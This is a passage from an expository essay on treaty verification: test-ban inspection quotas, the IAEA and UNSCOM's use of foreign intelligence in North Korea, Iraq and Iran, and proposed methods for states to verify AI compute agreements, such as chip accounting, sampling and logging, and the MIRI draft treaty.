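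A simple calculation shows what the gap was worth. Assume that seismometers record 50 ambiguous events a year in the Soviet Union and that inspectors choose among them at random. If one of the events is a secret test:

chance of visiting the test site = inspections ÷ ambiguous events

If the Soviet Union hid one test among 50 seismic events and inspectors chose events at random, they would have a 6 percent chance of visiting the test site with three inspections and a 14 percent chance with seven. If it hid five tests, the chance of visiting at least one would be about 28 percent with three inspections and 55 percent with seven. Inspectors could improve their odds by picking the most suspicious events, but they might also reach the right place and find nothing. Whether a 28 percent risk would deter a government depends on how badly it wants the tests and what it would lose if caught, which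 seismologists can't measure.

The Americans had lowered their demand from about twenty inspections a few years earlier, partly because better seismology had reduced the number of events they could not identify. But President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve any treaty, and senators would have attacked a low figure. Khrushchev believed that American negotiators had hinted that three would be acceptable, which they denied, and he told his colleagues and foreign visitors that inspection was a cover for spying. The two sides also had not agreed on how large an area inspectors could search. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests for itself. Underground testing continued for decades.

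Later technical arguments did not settle the question. Daley recounts Nancy Gallagher's history of the dispute over cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method is real, but its usefulness to a cheater depends on the geology, the cost of the digging and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to the cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying. Supporters emphasised the difficulty of the deception and the consequences of being caught. In the 1980s Paul Nitze, one of President Reagan's arms control advisers, offered a more practical standard, under which verification is good enough if it reveals a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Governments must still judge what is significant and how long they need.

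When states finally negotiated a comprehensive test ban in 1996, they dropped the annual quota. Under that treaty, which has never entered into force, a party can request an inspection after any suspicious event, but 30 of the 51 members of an executive council must approve it. Thirty was a compromise between governments that wanted a simple majority (26) and those that wanted two-thirds (34).

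## When intelligence and supply controls enter an agreed regime

A government that wants an inspection under the test-ban treaty may use its own intelligence to persuade the executive council. Inspectors in other cases have also depended on outside governments. In North Korea they used American satellite pictures to decide where to look, in Iraq they borrowed foreign listening equipment, and in Iran they worked alongside a system for approving imports. All three host governments eventually accused the inspectors of serving outside interests.

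### National evidence under the test-ban treaty

Under Article IV of the treaty, a request can rest on data from the treaty's international sensor network, on technical information from a state's national technical means, or on both. During the 1994 to 1996 negotiations, the United States insisted on allowing information from national technical means because its sensors might detect a small test that the network missed. China objected that few states own such equipment and that those that do could use it selectively against their rivals.

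The compromise admits national evidence if it is technical, which seems to rule out an informant's report, and if the state obtained it consistently with generally recognised principles of international law, including respect for other states' sovereignty. An inspection request must contain all the data behind it. The treaty organisation's director-general has six hours to pass the request to the accused state, which then has up to 72 hours to explain the event. The council must vote within 96 hours of receiving the request. If it finds the request frivolous or abusive, it can make the accuser pay for the preparations, or suspend its right to request inspections or to sit on the council.

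The treaty also limits what the accuser can learn. Inspectors may search at most 1,000 square kilometres, and the host can restrict access to sensitive sites within that area. The accuser may propose an observer, but the host can refuse. The inspectors work for the treaty organisation and take their own measurements of aftershocks and radioactive traces, so their findings do not depend on the intelligence that prompted the inspection.

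No government has yet used these rules. The duty to disclose is probably the strongest of them, since council members can compare the accuser's evidence with the network's data, which every party can obtain. But the duty may also lead a government whose best evidence comes from a secret sensor to keep quiet, or to submit a weaker case using only data it is willing to reveal.

### North Korea: American pictures and a refused inspection

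When the test-ban negotiations opened in January 1994, diplomats had recently seen North Korea reject an inspection partly because of where the evidence for it came from. North Korea, whose safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992, had declared that it separated a small quantity of plutonium once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. IAEA inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and the two did not match. The waste implied that North Korea had undeclared plutonium, though the analysis could not show whether it was grams or kilograms. In his briefing to the Security Council, reproduced in IAEA (1993), the agency's director general, Hans Blix, compared the samples to gloves from different pairs.

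The missing waste would be much harder to hide than the missing plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are about the size of a fist, but Blix estimated that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. For the 8 kilograms that the agency counts as a significant quantity:

waste = 8 kg × 200 m³ per kg = 1,600 m³

The United States gave the agency satellite pictures of the Yongbyon nuclear centre, although Blix named the supplier only as "a third party". In September 1992 two agency officials had visited a building there and seen a single storey containing military equipment. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed workers covering what looked like a waste store with earth, erasing the road to it and planting trees. Agency officials also visited another suspected site that September, decided it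 had nothing to do with nuclear work and dropped it.

Blix first sought an informal visit, which he thought North Korea would find easier to accept. On 9 February 1993 he formally requested a special inspection, the first the agency had requested for an undeclared site. Article 73 of the safeguards agreement allows special inspections when the state's information is not adequate for the agency to do its job. The article does not mention or exclude foreign intelligence. Access to additional places still requires the state's agreement, but if the agency's Board of Governors decides that action is "essential and urgent", it can call on the state to act without delay.

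The Board's 35 member governments met in closed session. Agency experts explained the mismatched samples and showed the pictures, and on 25 February the Board backed the request without a vote. In an interview published by the American laboratory PNNL, a former agency official recalled that the images were enough to win approval and said such presentations have since become more common.

North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency had used information from a third party. In March it also cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise. On 12 March it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In its statement, annexed to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), it argued that accepting the inspection would "legitimize the espionage acts by the United States" and begin to expose all its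 military bases. The agency answered that its own samples had raised its doubts, and that it could not then ignore information about the two sites. It offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets while still allowing sampling.

On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, according to WISE International. In March 1994 it stopped inspectors from completing agreed work at its reprocessing plant, the IAEA reported. That October, a deal with the United States postponed the question of the undeclared plutonium. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 without letting the agency sample the two sites.

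North Korea's complaint about espionage had some substance, because it was still formally at war with the United States, which had supplied the pictures and could have followed one inspection request with another. But a government that was hiding waste would have objected to any request, and North Korea had resisted the informal visits on the ground that the sites were military. The pictures helped to convince the Board, but they could not get inspectors into the sites.

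### Iraq: listening equipment inside the inspection system

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) could choose sites in Iraq to inspect for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, without Iraq's agreement to each visit. Security Council resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire after the 1991 Gulf War, gave it this power. The commission had little staff or equipment of its own, so governments lent it experts and aircraft and gave it information.

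Iraqi security units moved documents and equipment before inspectors arrived. In 1995 Scott Ritter, an American inspector, proposed that Israeli intelligence supply radio scanners for inspectors to carry. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM, approved their use in 1996, according to The Washington Post (1999). The scanners let inspectors listen to the units hiding material. The same units protected Saddam Hussein, and Ekeus said that in early 1997 he told Security Council members that the search might produce information useful for tracking him.

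Ritter maintained that UNSCOM controlled the scanners until March 1998 and discarded any intercepts about the president's safety. By his account, in a press report reposted by Global Policy Forum, the United States then pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw their support and took over the work. Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekeus, approved the change. American agencies gave Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest.

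In January 1999 American newspapers reported that some of this information had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes on Iraq the previous month. The Clinton administration confirmed the interceptions. It said that UNSCOM had asked for the help, that UN resolutions called for governments to provide it, and that Iraq was to blame for using the same institutions to guard its weapons and its leader, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

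In March, Gellman (1999) published a more damaging report in The Washington Post. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites. Inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes, but from March 1996, with Iraq's consent, relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio. Gellman reported that the Americans who installed and serviced the stations were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in them to intercept Iraqi military communications. Most of this traffic was unrelated to banned weapons. The CIA told Duelfer about the operation so that UNSCOM's staff would not interfere, but the US government did not inform Ekeus or Butler. US officials had considered the risk of discrediting arms inspections and thought discovery unlikely.

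Gellman relied on documents and anonymous officials. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians regularly took the stations apart and should have noticed anything extra. The State Department would neither confirm nor deny it. Its spokesman argued that Iraq was unique because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. But Iraq had agreed to the relay stations for carrying pictures of particular sites, and if Gellman's sources were right, the United States used them for another purpose.

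Inspections had ended before the press reports appeared. Iraq banned them on 5 August 1998 and ended monitoring on 31 October, and UNSCOM's staff left just before the December strikes. But the reports made it harder to send the staff back. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, Annan, Butler and Ekeus all denied knowing of the relay operation. That left them defending a commission they had apparently not controlled. Scoblic (1999), in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, attributes UNSCOM's demise to Iraq's refusal to disarm and the widening rift in the Security Council. Both were well under way before January 1999.

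The Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a commission called UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees and could not take instructions from their governments. Blix, who led it, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that inspectors share none in return. His teams had less than four months in Iraq before the American-led invasion of March 2003. He later said they had found something at only three of the sites intelligence agencies had suggested, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. American searchers led by Duelfer concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons stockpile in 1991. Iraq's obstruction therefore had motives besides protecting an arsenal, probably including fear for the president's safety.

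### Iran: an import control that the buyer signed

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to buy nuclear and dual-use goods through a procurement channel, a kind of control that suppliers usually impose on a buyer. The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), also limited Iran's nuclear programme and widened inspections in return for sanctions relief. Security Council resolution 2231 endorsed the channel and required every state to use it, according to *Information on the Procurement Channel*, a guide from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS).

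If a German company wanted to sell an Iranian chemical plant corrosion-resistant valves that were on the nuclear suppliers' dual-use list, the German government would send a proposal to the Security Council. An Iranian authority had to certify how the plant would use the valves. The Council forwarded the proposal to a working group of the nuclear deal's participants, including Iran, and their Joint Commission made a recommendation. According to a note by the UN Security Council (2016), the Council was deemed to approve a recommendation after five working days unless it adopted a resolution to reject it. Any permanent member could veto such a resolution, so the participants' recommendation was practically final.

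The participants saw the details of each sale and agreed to protect them, under the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Statement on Confidentiality* (2016). The IAEA could attend part of the working group's meetings as an observer. The deal gave the IAEA the right to check goods made specially for nuclear use after delivery, and gave the exporting state the same right for dual-use goods. Iran had therefore agreed in advance that German officials could visit the chemical plant, whereas American officials who want to check a Chinese buyer must ask China's commerce ministry each time.

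Some trade bypassed the channel. Companies modifying the Fordow enrichment plant or modernising the Arak reactor only had to give ten days' notice, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)*. The institute also noted that if someone alleged an illicit sale, the country of manufacture reported whether the item had needed approval, and no outside body checked the answer. The channel handled few proposals. According to a 2018 report to the UN Security Council, the working group had recommended eight of 13 proposals from three states and was still reviewing three, and the supplier states had withdrawn the other two.

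The United States left the deal in May 2018 and lost its seat in the working group. It then restored its own sanctions, which could penalise companies for sales that the channel had approved. Iran began exceeding the deal's nuclear limits in 2019 and stopped the additional inspections in February 2021.

### The return of UN sanctions

Iran had also accepted a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring the old sanctions. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, the earlier UN resolutions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. Iran stated in the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments.

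Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council failed to adopt a resolution continuing sanctions relief, and on 26 September it failed to adopt one from China and Russia that would have allowed more time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). Britain says six earlier resolutions came back into force on 28 September, or the evening of 27 September in New York.

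Russia, China and Iran maintain that the snapback was invalid and that resolution 2231 expired in October 2025, ending the Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear file, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The sanctions committee formally exists again but had no chair or panel of experts in September 2026, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). The procurement channel has ended either way. If the snapback was valid, the earlier bans replaced the channel, and if it was not, the channel's ten-year term ran out in October 2025.

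### Inspections in Iran after the bombing

The IAEA's ordinary safeguards, which do not depend on the 2015 deal, have also drawn on intelligence. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of nuclear documents from a Tehran warehouse, and Israel gave material from it to the agency and to other governments. Inspectors took samples at one undeclared site in 2019 and found uranium particles. In January 2020 they asked to visit two more. Iran refused for months, objecting that the requests rested on Israeli fabrications, but let them in after a Board resolution. Samples from those sites also contained uranium, so the agency had confirmed important parts of Israel's accusations with its own evidence.

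On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, partly because of its unsatisfactory answers about these sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Iran called the resolution an "excuse" for the war, and its parliament voted to suspend cooperation, according to CNA's *Iran says it cannot guarantee safety of UN nuclear inspectors, suspends cooperation*. A government that had supplied evidence against Iran was now bombing places the agency inspected. The order of events does not prove that the agency helped the attackers, and Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan had been public knowledge for years.

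Grossi, who now heads the agency, said in January 2026 that inspectors had visited all 13 declared facilities that the attackers had not targeted, but none of the three main bombed sites, according to Reuters' *Iran* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. According to WSOC-TV's *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites*, an interim agreement in June called for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. The article also reported that Grossi predicted inspections would follow, while Iran's foreign ministry denied that visits to the bombed sites were scheduled. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

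By November the inspectors had not entered the bombed sites. They had most recently inspected the Bushehr power plant, from 12 to 15 September. The Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* describes Bushehr as the only facility inspected since June 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Grossi's figure in January. Iran's last known stockpile included 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Grossi told reporters on 18 November that he could not say where this material was, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. In October he had told the Security Council that observing the sites from outside could not replace access, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reported.

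Iran objects that an enemy could exploit inspections. Its atomic chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that visiting the bombed sites would "complete the enemy's operations" (Tawfeeq, 2025, *Iran refuses inspection of nuclear sites until IAEA provides new guidelines*). A deputy foreign minister suggested in November 2026 that the IAEA probably wanted to assess how well American weapons had worked. When the United States offered up to $20 million for information on the nuclear programme, Iran wrote to the agency about keeping its work confidential. The agency also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the 2025 war began.

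### What a firewall could and could not do

A firewall between intelligence and inspection has to control what information inspectors receive and what they pass on. The IAEA tests incoming tips with its own samples, and this practice has a fairly good record. In North Korea, inspectors dropped one suspicion after a visit, and in Iran they confirmed one. The practice did not secure consent to inspection, since North Korea refused entry and Iran gave way only under pressure. It also cannot correct for what governments choose not to share, so a state with powerful enemies will receive more scrutiny than one whose violations no capable intelligence agency wants to expose.

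Outgoing information is harder to control. UNMOVIC's employment rules dealt with inspectors on loan, but they would not have revealed an antenna inside a relay station. To find one, the host or a neutral body would have to examine the equipment and supervise its maintenance. Ekeus's doubts show how much people had relied on Iraqi technicians to do this. Inspectors can also carry information out in their memories. In 1999 a senior American official acknowledged that the government debriefed Americans who had served on UNSCOM teams, though they did not report separately while they served.

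A firewall also offers little protection against attack, because a declaration reveals to other governments which buildings matter. India and Pakistan addressed that danger in 1988 by agreeing not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of them every year. Iran asked for a similar prohibition at the IAEA's General Conference in September 2025, but the proposal did not reach the agenda.

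It is hard to isolate the effect of a firewall on consent in any of these countries. North Korea and Iran had other reasons to refuse, and UNMOVIC's one-way rule operated for only a few months, while an invasion force gathered nearby. The clearest evidence that a leak can harm an inspectorate comes from Iraq, but the inspectorate there was already failing.

Baker expects owners of AI chips to fear that inspections would expose their data and software to spies and saboteurs. He argues that privacy-preserving methods could largely address this fear, and that states accepted the remaining risk of having inspectors and equipment near their nuclear secrets. The Iraqi relay stations are a reason to be less confident about the equipment, because an owner who lets a foreign government install and service a monitoring device has to trust the people who maintain it as well as its method.

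## Monitoring AI data centres by agreement

Suppose the United States and China each promised to declare every AI training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, giving the site, the number and type of chips, the dates and the total operations. Each side would also list its AI data centres and let the other's inspectors check the list. The agreement would not restrict training, so a party could break it only by training a large model in secret or declaring something false. No such agreement exists. The AI dialogue that the two governments announced in September 2026 has no verification mechanisms, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

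The imagined threshold is between two and three times the 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations that Meta reported for training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. A site with 100,000 H100 chips could reach the threshold within a month. At its peak an H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that:

time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations = 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (100,000 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

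That is about 2.9 million chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. To rule out a secret run, inspectors have to show that the host did not have 2.9 million chip-days to spare. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspectors test the register, and the host then argues that the unexplained chip-days are too few for a violation.

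Over 90 days the site has 9 million chip-days, and up to 32 percent of them could go unexplained without leaving room for a secret run. But an H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer who trained in 8-bit would need only 16 percent. Developers can also spread one run over several sites. Four such sites that each left 10 percent of their chip-days unexplained would together have 3.6 million, enough for a secret run. Inspectors therefore have to apply the limit on unexplained chip-days to the whole country, including small sites.

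### Counting and sampling chips

The host would first give the other side a list of its data centres, with the model and serial number of every AI chip. Cloud companies already keep such lists for their own use, but no government sends them to a rival. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that self-reporting does not replace external verification, so inspectors would visit, count the chips, seal the racks and install cameras. Inspectors already use these techniques at nuclear plants, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could use them in data centres immediately. The host would reveal how many chips it has, how it has arranged them and how it guards the building, but it would not have to reveal any code.

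Inspectors also need to know whether someone has altered the chips, for example by disabling a monitoring function. They cannot open 100,000 chips, but they can open a random sample:

chance of finding a fault = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

Here f is the share of chips that someone has altered and n is the number that inspectors examine. The chance that one randomly chosen chip is sound is 1 − f, so the chance that all n are sound is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. If 1 percent of the chips are faulty and inspectors examine 300:

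1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%

The size of the site hardly affects the result, so testing 300 chips would work almost as well in a data centre with a million. But the formula holds only if the inspectors choose the chips and their test never misses an altered one. A test that misses half of the altered chips lowers the chance of finding one to 78 percent. If only 0.1 percent of the chips are altered, a perfect test on 300 chips has a 26 percent chance of finding one.

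Inspectors may not need to find such small violations. One percent of the site is 1,000 chips, which would take eight years to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A cheater who wanted to finish within a year would need about 8,000 chips, or 8 percent, and inspectors who examined 36 chips would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. This applies Nitze's standard to data centres. Inspectors who look only for violations that matter can examine far fewer chips than those who look for any violation.

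### Physical access in place of new technology

Counting and opening chips does not show what they compute. Even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Many of those tools are still years away. Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often make up for immature technology, because inspectors who control the equipment can limit what it can do.

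Their most promising example is a limit on the links between chips. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange updates to it. Answering users' questions takes a much smaller group of chips and sends out mostly text. Under the limit, a group of 128 chips would have fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything outside. If the group sent out 100,000 words or word fragments a second, at four bytes each, it would need 0.4 megabytes a second. Suppose that the outside link carried 1 megabyte a second, and that a model with a trillion adjustable numbers needed a one-byte update for each:

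time for one round of updates = 10<sup>12</sup> bytes ÷ 10<sup>6</sup> bytes per second = 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or nearly 12 days

A normal training run exchanges updates between chips over many thousands of rounds, so it needs faster links than running a finished model does. That gap is narrowing as developers learn to compress the updates and exchange them less often, and a service that generates video needs a faster link than one that generates text. Under a limit on link speed, the host would disclose its cabling plan and give up using the affected chips for large training runs, but it would keep its code private. Nobody operates such a regime yet, though Scher and Thiergart think it would require only minor changes to existing technology.

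Inspectors could also try to recognise training from outside by its power use and network traffic. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult if a government is trying to mislead the inspectors. It would be easier if the host let inspectors see sample workloads to learn what legitimate use looks like, which MIRI's *Summary* of their work also recommends. This would require the host to disclose some code, at least temporarily.

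### Logs kept by the chips

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, proposed a way for chips to record the training they are used for. The chip's built-in software would occasionally copy the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from the chip's memory. It would then store a hash of the copy, a short code that changes if the weights change but can't be used to reconstruct them. The developer would separately save each training run's data and settings, along with a series of intermediate versions of the model.

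Inspectors later choose chips at random and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer must produce the record of a declared run that explains it. The inspectors check that the record is genuine by repeating parts of the run on computers that both sides trust and comparing the results. A hash that no declared run explains is evidence of a violation. Shavit also wants inspectors to track the supply of chips, so that no one can collect a large number outside the system.

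The same sampling formula applies to the record. If the developer saved 100,000 intermediate versions of the model during a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, repeating the segment between two versions would take about 29 chip-days. Repeating 300 random segments would take about 8,800 chip-days, or nine days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips. If 1 percent of the segments in the record were false, this check would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. With only 10,000 versions, the same check would take three months. Saving more versions requires more storage, though, and 100,000 copies of a trillion-byte model would fill 100 petabytes.

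Shavit's full scheme remains a proposal. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues published a working version of its central step, proving that a developer performed a claimed training run, but other researchers soon found ways to forge such proofs. Identical calculations can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors need to know how much difference to tolerate. A host that can rewrite a chip's built-in software can stop it from logging, so the scheme also depends on examining chips for alterations.

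### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues combine these ideas so that no single method has to work perfectly. Their 2025 working paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews, covers AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. It describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

One of the six layers of verification uses security features built into the chips, some of which are already common. In confidential computing, for example, a chip encrypts the data it is working on and signs a statement of which code it ran. The next two layers use separate devices. Network taps copy the data that passes between chips, and a protected computer checks whether the traffic fits the declared work. Analog sensors, such as power meters, estimate how much computing took place, and inspectors compare the estimate with the total for the declared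 jobs. The other three layers rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

Features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, according to Baker and colleagues, but existing chips may not be secure enough, and the verifying state has to trust the chips' supplier. Operators could fit some external taps and sensors to chips they already own. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both the chip features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress on many problems, including tamper-proof enclosures.

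The case for six layers depends heavily on how independent they are. Suppose each layer had a 50 percent chance of catching a particular violation. If all six worked independently, the chance that at least one would catch it would be:

1 − 0.5<sup>6</sup> ≈ 98%

But a government that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens both the whistleblower and interview layers, and a host that can tamper with one device can probably tamper with others. If the three layers based on people always succeeded or failed together, and so did the three based on technology, the chance would be only 75 percent. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", which is plausible for a chip feature and a foreign spy, but less so for two devices in the same server room.

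Some newer designs try to do without a processor that both sides trust. This matters because Chinese officials worry about hidden functions in American chips, and American inspectors would worry about the same in Chinese ones. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* relies on network taps and on controlling how information enters and leaves the system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on checking whether declared work is what the host says it is, and whether the known data centres are doing anything else.

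### The Oxford survey

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford survey, makes the pessimistic assumptions that developers can spread training over many data centres with little loss, that better algorithms quickly make a given amount of compute more powerful, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might cover that work. On these assumptions, states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation. The survey rates such rules as verifiable after five years of serious effort, but predicts only limited progress on AI-enabled weapons. These ratings are based on researchers' judgement rather than trials.

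Besides special-purpose hardware inside data centres, the survey proposes a "mutually verified data center". Both parties would inspect this facility, which might be on neutral ground, until each was satisfied that it had no hidden equipment. The host could then send sensitive code and data there for checks, and the other party would receive only the results. Shavit's scheme and several of Baker's layers also need such a facility, so it may be the most useful one for governments to build first. It would also be an obvious target for both countries' spies.

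| Method | What the host hands over | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Sites, chip models and serial numbers | Exists inside companies; no exchange between governments |
| Inspections, seals and cameras | Entry to the building, chip numbers and layout | Exists in nuclear safeguards; usable now |
| Limits on links between chips | Cabling plan and the freedom to train on those chips | Proposed, using largely existing technology |
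| Chip logs | Hashes, and training records for a trusted computer | Proposed; researchers have tested the central step |
| Confidential computing | A signed statement of which code ran | Exists on recent Nvidia chips, but not secure enough for the most sensitive work |
| Network taps | Internal traffic, inside a protected device | Proposed; some components may already exist |
| Power meters and other sensors | Readings of electricity use | Meters exist; the method of checking is proposed |
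| Mutually verified data centre | Samples of code, data and models | Proposed |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Access to staff, with legal protection for them | Exists in other fields |

How much of this moves from proposal to practice will depend on money and time. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

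### Separating the proof from the secrets

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security depends partly on how well inspectors can separate proof of compliance from secret information, a property Daley calls "filterability". Warhead counts under New START had high filterability because inspectors counted the warheads under covers. Vaccine plant inspections have low filterability because the equipment that shows what a plant could make also shows how the company makes its products.

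Monitoring a data centre is difficult because the best evidence that a training run was legitimate is the code, the data and the resulting model, which the developer wants to keep secret. But computation has an advantage over brewing or vaccine production, because cryptographers have developed methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct without showing the data. A Lawfare article argues that the United States and China could use such methods to check each other's compliance with an AI treaty and keep their secrets.

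Few measurements of leakage from such systems exist, because governments have yet to build most of them. Information theory does provide an upper limit. A check that returns only "pass" or "fail" reveals at most one bit, the smallest unit of information. A model with a trillion weights of eight bits each contains 8 trillion bits. Even a million checks would reveal no more than:

1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000,000 ≈ one part in 8 million

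That limit holds only if nothing but the answer leaves the protected computer. The time or electricity a check uses might reveal more, and a network tap that stored raw traffic could hold much of the model. A party could also learn something valuable from a single bit, such as whether a rival had trained a model on a particular dataset. The parties would therefore have to agree on every program in advance, and on who may examine and repair the device.

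Other information cannot be filtered. An inventory shows the other side where the chips are and how many each site holds, and no cryptographic method can hide that from inspectors who have to visit. A government that feared sabotage of its data centres would probably worry more about this list than about the hashes. It could ask the inspectors to report to an international body that keeps the addresses secret, though the inspectors would still know them.

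### Finding undeclared chips

The accounts of declared sites can all balance while a party trains a model somewhere else. Satellites can find large data centres, but the imagined threshold does not require a large one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the size at which searchers could find a hidden facility at 10,000 H100-equivalents. It acknowledges that this number comes from one open-source analysis and that deliberate concealment needs more study. A site of that size would take:

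2.9 million chip-days ÷ 10,000 chips ≈ 290 days

A country could therefore secretly complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about ten months at a site near the limit of detection. Three such sites working together would take a little over three months. If the figure of 10,000 is too optimistic, the country could use even larger sites without being detected.

This is why Scher and Thiergart prefer to follow the chips from the factory. Inspectors would calculate, much as the IAEA does for plutonium:

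chips unaccounted for = opening stock + production + imports − exports − scrapped chips − chips found at declared sites

The host would have to hand over production and customs records and prove that it had destroyed the chips it scrapped. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium solution because each has a serial number. The opening stock is hard to establish, since companies bought millions of chips before anyone thought of declaring them. If a country had 5 million chips and its records were wrong by 1 percent, 50,000 chips would be unaccounted for, enough to reach the threshold in about two months. Inspectors might also ask to visit suspicious buildings at short notice, which would raise the problems that have kept the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections unused.

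### Denial inside the MIRI treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI built under current conditions to kill everyone, has drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The ban would cover runs as large as those behind some models already released by 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and better algorithms keep making each operation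 more productive.

A lower threshold makes hidden chips matter far more. The 10,000-chip site that needed ten months for 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need only three days for 10<sup>24</sup>. The draft therefore prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 chips would take five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the limit suits the ban. But they could perform 10<sup>22</sup> in about 18 days, so a small group could carry out runs that are supposed to need approval. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and the limit would apply to universities and ordinary companies as well as AI developers.

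Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities, until engineers developed tamper-resistant functions that could distinguish training from everyday use. To locate existing chips, the coalition would combine mandatory reports, supply-chain records, power data, challenge inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. The draft expressly supports separate efforts by the United States and China to check compliance.

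The draft would also ban some research, because better algorithms could make small training runs dangerous. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers to check compliance. This is probably the hardest part of the draft to verify, because research can't be tracked by serial number as hardware can, and the same idea might improve both a medical model and a superintelligent one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines ways to verify such a ban and warns that others could misuse these methods and that cheats could learn from research on them.

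The draft provides cooperative verification, though of an unusually intrusive kind, for states that join, and denial for those that stay out. The coalition would control exports of AI chips and of the materials and machines used to make them. It could add sanctions and visa bans, and it would disrupt work on superintelligence if it considered that necessary. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join once the United States and China had. Those that refused would face a limit they had not accepted, backed by a threat much like MAIM. They would be worse off than states outside the chemical convention, which forbids its parties to sell certain chemicals to non-members but does not threaten to interfere with non-members' laboratories.

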